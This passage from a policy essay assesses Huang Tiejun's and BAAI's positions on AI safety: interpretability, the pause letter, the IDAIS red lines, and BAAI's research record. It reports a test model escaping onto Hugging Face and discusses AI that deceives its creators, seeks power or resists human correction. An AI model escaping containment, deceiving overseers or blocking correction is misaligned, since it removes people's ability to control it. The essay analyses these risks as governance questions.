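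These criticisms are fair, but they weaken the countermeasures more than the diagnosis. Logogram notes that the sources of risk in the diagnosis roughly match categories that Western researchers had already proposed: assurance (being able to check what a system is doing), robustness, and specification (giving it the right goal).

### Huang's views in 2026

Huang sounded calmer at the 2026 conference. He told reporters that self-improving AI was "feasible but not controllable", according to Zhidongxi, but he did not want to exaggerate the danger. He said that AI needs electricity and people need food, so AI and people might coexist rationally.

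This is a weak reason for confidence, because two parties with different needs can still come into conflict. Power stations and farms, for example, can compete for the same land and water.

*智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* (Ren, 2026) reports that Huang compared humans and AI to parents and children at the same conference. The comparison has some merit, because parents' influence does not depend on always being stronger than their children, and much of it comes from the years before the children grow up. But children inherit a human capacity for affection, while an AI system would have to acquire something similar from its training, and developers would need a way to check that it had.

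Checking would be much easier if people understood how the models work. Huang's position on this has changed. The 2021 paper treated interpretability as part of the foundation of a secure AGI. In 2023, BAAI warned that developers had made their breakthroughs largely by trial and error, that the mechanisms remained unclear, and that the world knew very little about how to build a safe AI system. But in a 2026 interview in Geopolitechs, Huang wanted developers to scale up the method that worked and leave later researchers to explain it. "I used to think that way myself," he said of the demand for theory first.

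The two positions are consistent, because people can build a powerful model without understanding it, and that lack of understanding makes it dangerous. Huang said that he did not consider the principles useless. He also argued that scientists can study the laws of artificial intelligence only once it exists. The interpretability research that Tegmark promoted at the 2023 conference supports this argument, because it requires trained networks to analyze.

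They are much harder to combine as a plan. If BAAI was right that people could not control a strict AGI once they had built it, some understanding has to come before they build it. BAAI also thought that nobody could predict when that would happen, so developers who scale first and leave the explanation to later researchers could build a strict AGI without knowing it.

Huang's comparison with the Wright brothers does not address this problem. Early aeroplanes crashed, and their designers learned from the wreckage and built better ones. That worked because everyone else could try again after a crash killed the people on board. Huang's approach suits systems whose failures people can survive and correct, which probably still describes most AI in 2026. He has not explained how much people should understand about a machine that might prevent them from correcting it before they switch it on.

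## What did Huang propose, and what did BAAI do?

In the known accounts of his talks at the 2023 and 2024 conferences, Huang proposes no remedy. The closest he comes is Level 1 of his 2024 timetable, where people can choose "rational trust" over giving up effort, but this is an attitude rather than a step a developer or regulator could take. His proposals come from open letters, interviews and the 2026 conference.

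At that conference a reporter asked how robots would handle unpredictable situations. According to Zhidongxi, Huang replied that engineers would never let a machine act as it pleased and would keep its behaviour within rules. He called a robot's intentions completely transparent and said engineers could monitor what it perceives and intends, and step in before it moves.

Yet according to Ren, Huang called AI a black box at the same conference and said that people could not control it or ensure that it would only benefit them. These claims are hard to reconcile, unless Huang meant only that a robot's planned movements are visible before its motors carry them out. A separate program could then block any movement that brought an arm too close to someone.

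### The pause letter and the red lines

In 2023 Huang had backed a much more drastic proposal, the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the letter to 22 March. Logogram lists Huang as a signatory, which is consistent with what Zhang Hongjiang told WIRED that June.

Logogram does not give Huang's reasons. Zeng Yi, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed and explained why in an interview by Shen (2023) for the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao. He said that AI companies were all building large models, but few talked about how to prevent the risks. He doubted that six months would be long enough to prepare, but thought it much better than not preparing at all.

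A year later Huang signed the statement of the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. BAAI helped organize the meeting, and two of its other leaders, Wang Zhongyuan and Zhang, also signed. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. They also proposed measures to prevent anyone from developing such systems, and on the second day they presented the plan to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Huang did not sign the statements from the Oxford meeting in 2023 or the Venice meeting in September 2024. Zhang signed both, and Wang signed the Venice one.

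The Beijing statement is stricter than the pause letter in that its bans have no end date, but more permissive in that developers could build a system of any power that complied with them. Huang later described self-improving AI as "feasible but not controllable", which is a good argument for the first ban.

The lines pose a difficulty because they concern what systems can do, and many of those abilities are useful. A program that finds security holes can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. By April 2026, participants at the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, judged that the most advanced AI could find and exploit holes in every major operating system and browser. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research reproduces their statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). If the ban on cyberattacks covers ability as well as use, developers have already crossed that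 line.

Zhang reached a similar conclusion in Yicai's *专访张宏江* (2026), an interview from that September. He feared that AI had crossed some of the five lines in July, when OpenAI's escaped test model got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He was most troubled that nobody had designed the model to be malicious.

He also thought AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests leave physical traces that satellites and seismometers can detect, and few organisations other than states carry them out. AI models are software, and many competing companies build them. The red lines are the most precise remedy Huang has endorsed, but they need a way of checking compliance that does not yet exist.

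### Spears and shields

By mid-2025 Huang was making a different argument. When an interviewer asked whether it was contradictory to push for both more capable and safer AI, he replied that people should build stronger shields, not blunt a spear because they worry that it is too sharp. He was playing on the Chinese word for "contradiction" (矛盾), which literally means "spear-shield" and comes from an old story about a merchant who boasts that his spear can pierce anything and that nothing can pierce his shield. A customer then asks what would happen if he used one against the other.

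Huang gave no sign in the interview that he regretted supporting a pause. Taken literally, though, his two positions conflict. If developers should never hold back a capability because it is dangerous, then danger was no reason to pause in 2023 either. As Logogram notes, a six-month pause may not make existing AI less capable, but it does interrupt work on making it more capable.

On the most favourable reading, Huang always wanted defences to keep up with capabilities, and a pause was one way of giving them time. Suppose, for illustration, that capabilities advance by two units a month and defences by one, so the gap between them grows by one unit a month. A six-month pause in capabilities would let defences close the gap by six units, but six months after development resumed, the gap would be back to its old size. Doubling the speed of work on defences would instead stop the gap from growing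 for as long as that speed was kept up.

Huang has also asked for that faster work. On another occasion, undated in Logogram's account, he called for people to invest as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. Zhang told Yicai that spending on AI safety research was far too low. He recalled a Berkeley professor at the Oxford meeting asking what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The Yicai reporter guessed 95%. Equal spending would not guarantee equal progress, because making a model more capable may be easier than making it safe.

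A less charitable reading is that Huang gave up little by signing. BAAI's own models were well behind GPT-4, so the pause would have held back OpenAI while letting BAAI catch up. There is no direct evidence that he thought this way, and anyone worried about the risks could have shared Zeng's reasons. But Huang's priorities since then have leaned towards building more capable AI. In the early 2026 interview that Geopolitechs translated, he said that the priority was "engineering and scaling", and safety did not come up. Zeng was still arguing for caution that February, in an interview that China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran under the words "Better slow than sorry".

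Huang apparently thought the letter had worked. In the same 2025 interview, he claimed it was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. So by his own account, he did not turn to shields out of a belief that laboratories had ignored the letter.

That claim is implausible. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, a period that ended in September 2023, and it covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name. OpenAI released several major models in the meantime, including o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Logogram also cites many signs that OpenAI was saving the name GPT-5 because it worried that a modest improvement would disappoint people. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025.

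The spear-and-shield metaphor suits misuse, where an attacker holds the spear and somebody else can hold the shield. It doesn't suit a loss of control, where the AI acts without anyone directing it. If BAAI was right that people could not control a strict AGI, no defense against it would be strong enough, and the only protection would be not to build one.

Defenses take time to build, even against misuse. The London statement recommended giving trusted defenders early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them. It also called for governments and developers to delay wider release where necessary, under legally binding rules. Pausing the release of individual models while defenses are built is probably the best way to combine Huang's two positions.

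### Why build AGI at all?

Huang has described AGI's "core mission" as being the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation, according to Logogram, which does not say when. AGI would help people deal with climate change and "transcend the limitations of the human body". It would expand into space while humans "watch over" the Earth. He had similar hopes in 2015, when he wrote that a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and that people might merge into its further evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen."

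Several of these benefits probably do not require AGI in BAAI's strict sense. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026) describes an agent that BAAI developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital to help doctors read heart scans. Wang said it diagnosed heart disease as accurately as the hospital's top cardiologists. It did not need to match people at anything else. Research on climate or ageing could likewise benefit from AI that is excellent at science but remains a tool.

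Expansion into space without people, by contrast, needs machines that can manage entirely without human help. This is the part of Huang's mission that gives a reason to build a strict AGI, which BAAI said called for strict precautions. People are also least likely to agree on this part, because it depends on whether they would regard a civilisation of machines as a continuation of their own.

Another problem is that a guardian strong enough to protect humanity from every serious threat would also be strong enough to overrule it. Huang seems aware that people's role would shrink. He asked of the AI he expected in about 2044, "what will be left for us to do?"

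Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, was less worried when he spoke with Huang at the 2026 conference. Ren reports him saying that people are always afraid of new technologies, and that the first use of fire was at least as significant and frightening as AI. Fire does show that people can learn to live with something dangerous, but it has no goals and can't work out how to avoid being put out.

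### What BAAI promised and did

In its October 2023 article in Huanqiu, BAAI made several commitments in support of China's Global AI Governance Initiative:

- to build a fully open-source technical base for AI, which others could share and help to develop;
- to keep researching the interpretability, robustness and trustworthiness of algorithms;
- to research safety and value alignment for large models, and ways of evaluating their safety;
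- to turn that research into tools for AI governance around the world.

BAAI's record is clearest on open source, which it already practiced. Lin Yonghua, its vice-president and chief engineer, said in June 2023 that its mission was to build models, datasets and evaluation tools and release them all for commercial use, according to Wen Hui Bao's *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落* (2023). BAAI then had nearly 200 full-time researchers. Three years later it released FlagOS 2.1, software that lets AI run on 32 chips from 18 manufacturers.

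Open source can improve safety by letting outsiders examine a model, which helps interpretability research. But Zhang pointed out that people can easily adapt a model for misuse once its trained parameters are public, and nobody can recall the copies. The benefits almost certainly outweigh this risk for a model that reads heart scans, but they might not for one that could help to design a pathogen.

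BAAI had presented its evaluation platform, FlagEval, four months before it made the promise, and in 2024 it said it would release Emu 3 only after safety tests. At the 2026 conference it launched an agent that identifies harmful proteins, one of four new agents listed in Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). The others diagnose heart disease, do scientific research and follow the conference's talks. The London statement asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and a tool like the protein agent might help with that if it also recognises dangerous proteins that look unlike any known ones.

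The evidence on alignment and interpretability is much thinner. Logogram concludes that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". This is an informed opinion, since the essay gives no count of papers, and BAAI may have published more than the essay suggests. The essay compares BAAI with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed and which it credits with one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. State backing therefore doesn't prevent a laboratory from making safety a large part of its work.

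BAAI is also unusually well suited to the task. Huang told The Intellectual that it has fairly stable funding and teams. He also says that some work is beyond universities and unwanted by companies, and much safety research fits that description. Logogram's criticism is persuasive by Huang's own standard of equal investment, since most of what BAAI launched in 2026 extended what AI can do.

BAAI has done more as a host and publicist. After the 2023 forum and the 2024 IDAIS meeting, it gave an opening slot at its 2026 conference to Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who spoke about AI safety. Diffie wanted developers to write a precise specification, then the program, then a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. He expected AI to help with the proofs. The method works well when someone can state exactly what a program must never do, but nobody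 has written such a specification for "never harm people". BAAI also issued a report on AI trends that January, warning that the risks were shifting from obvious errors towards manipulation and deception, according to Zhang Xinyue (2026) in the technology outlet TMTPost.

BAAI may have had its greatest influence through the people who worked there. Ren lists Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who led the WuDao project, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI among the company founders who came through the laboratory. Tang signed the Venice statement, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing one. It is unclear how much BAAI influenced either signature, but Zhipu builds large models, so its leaders can apply the red lines to their own company's work.
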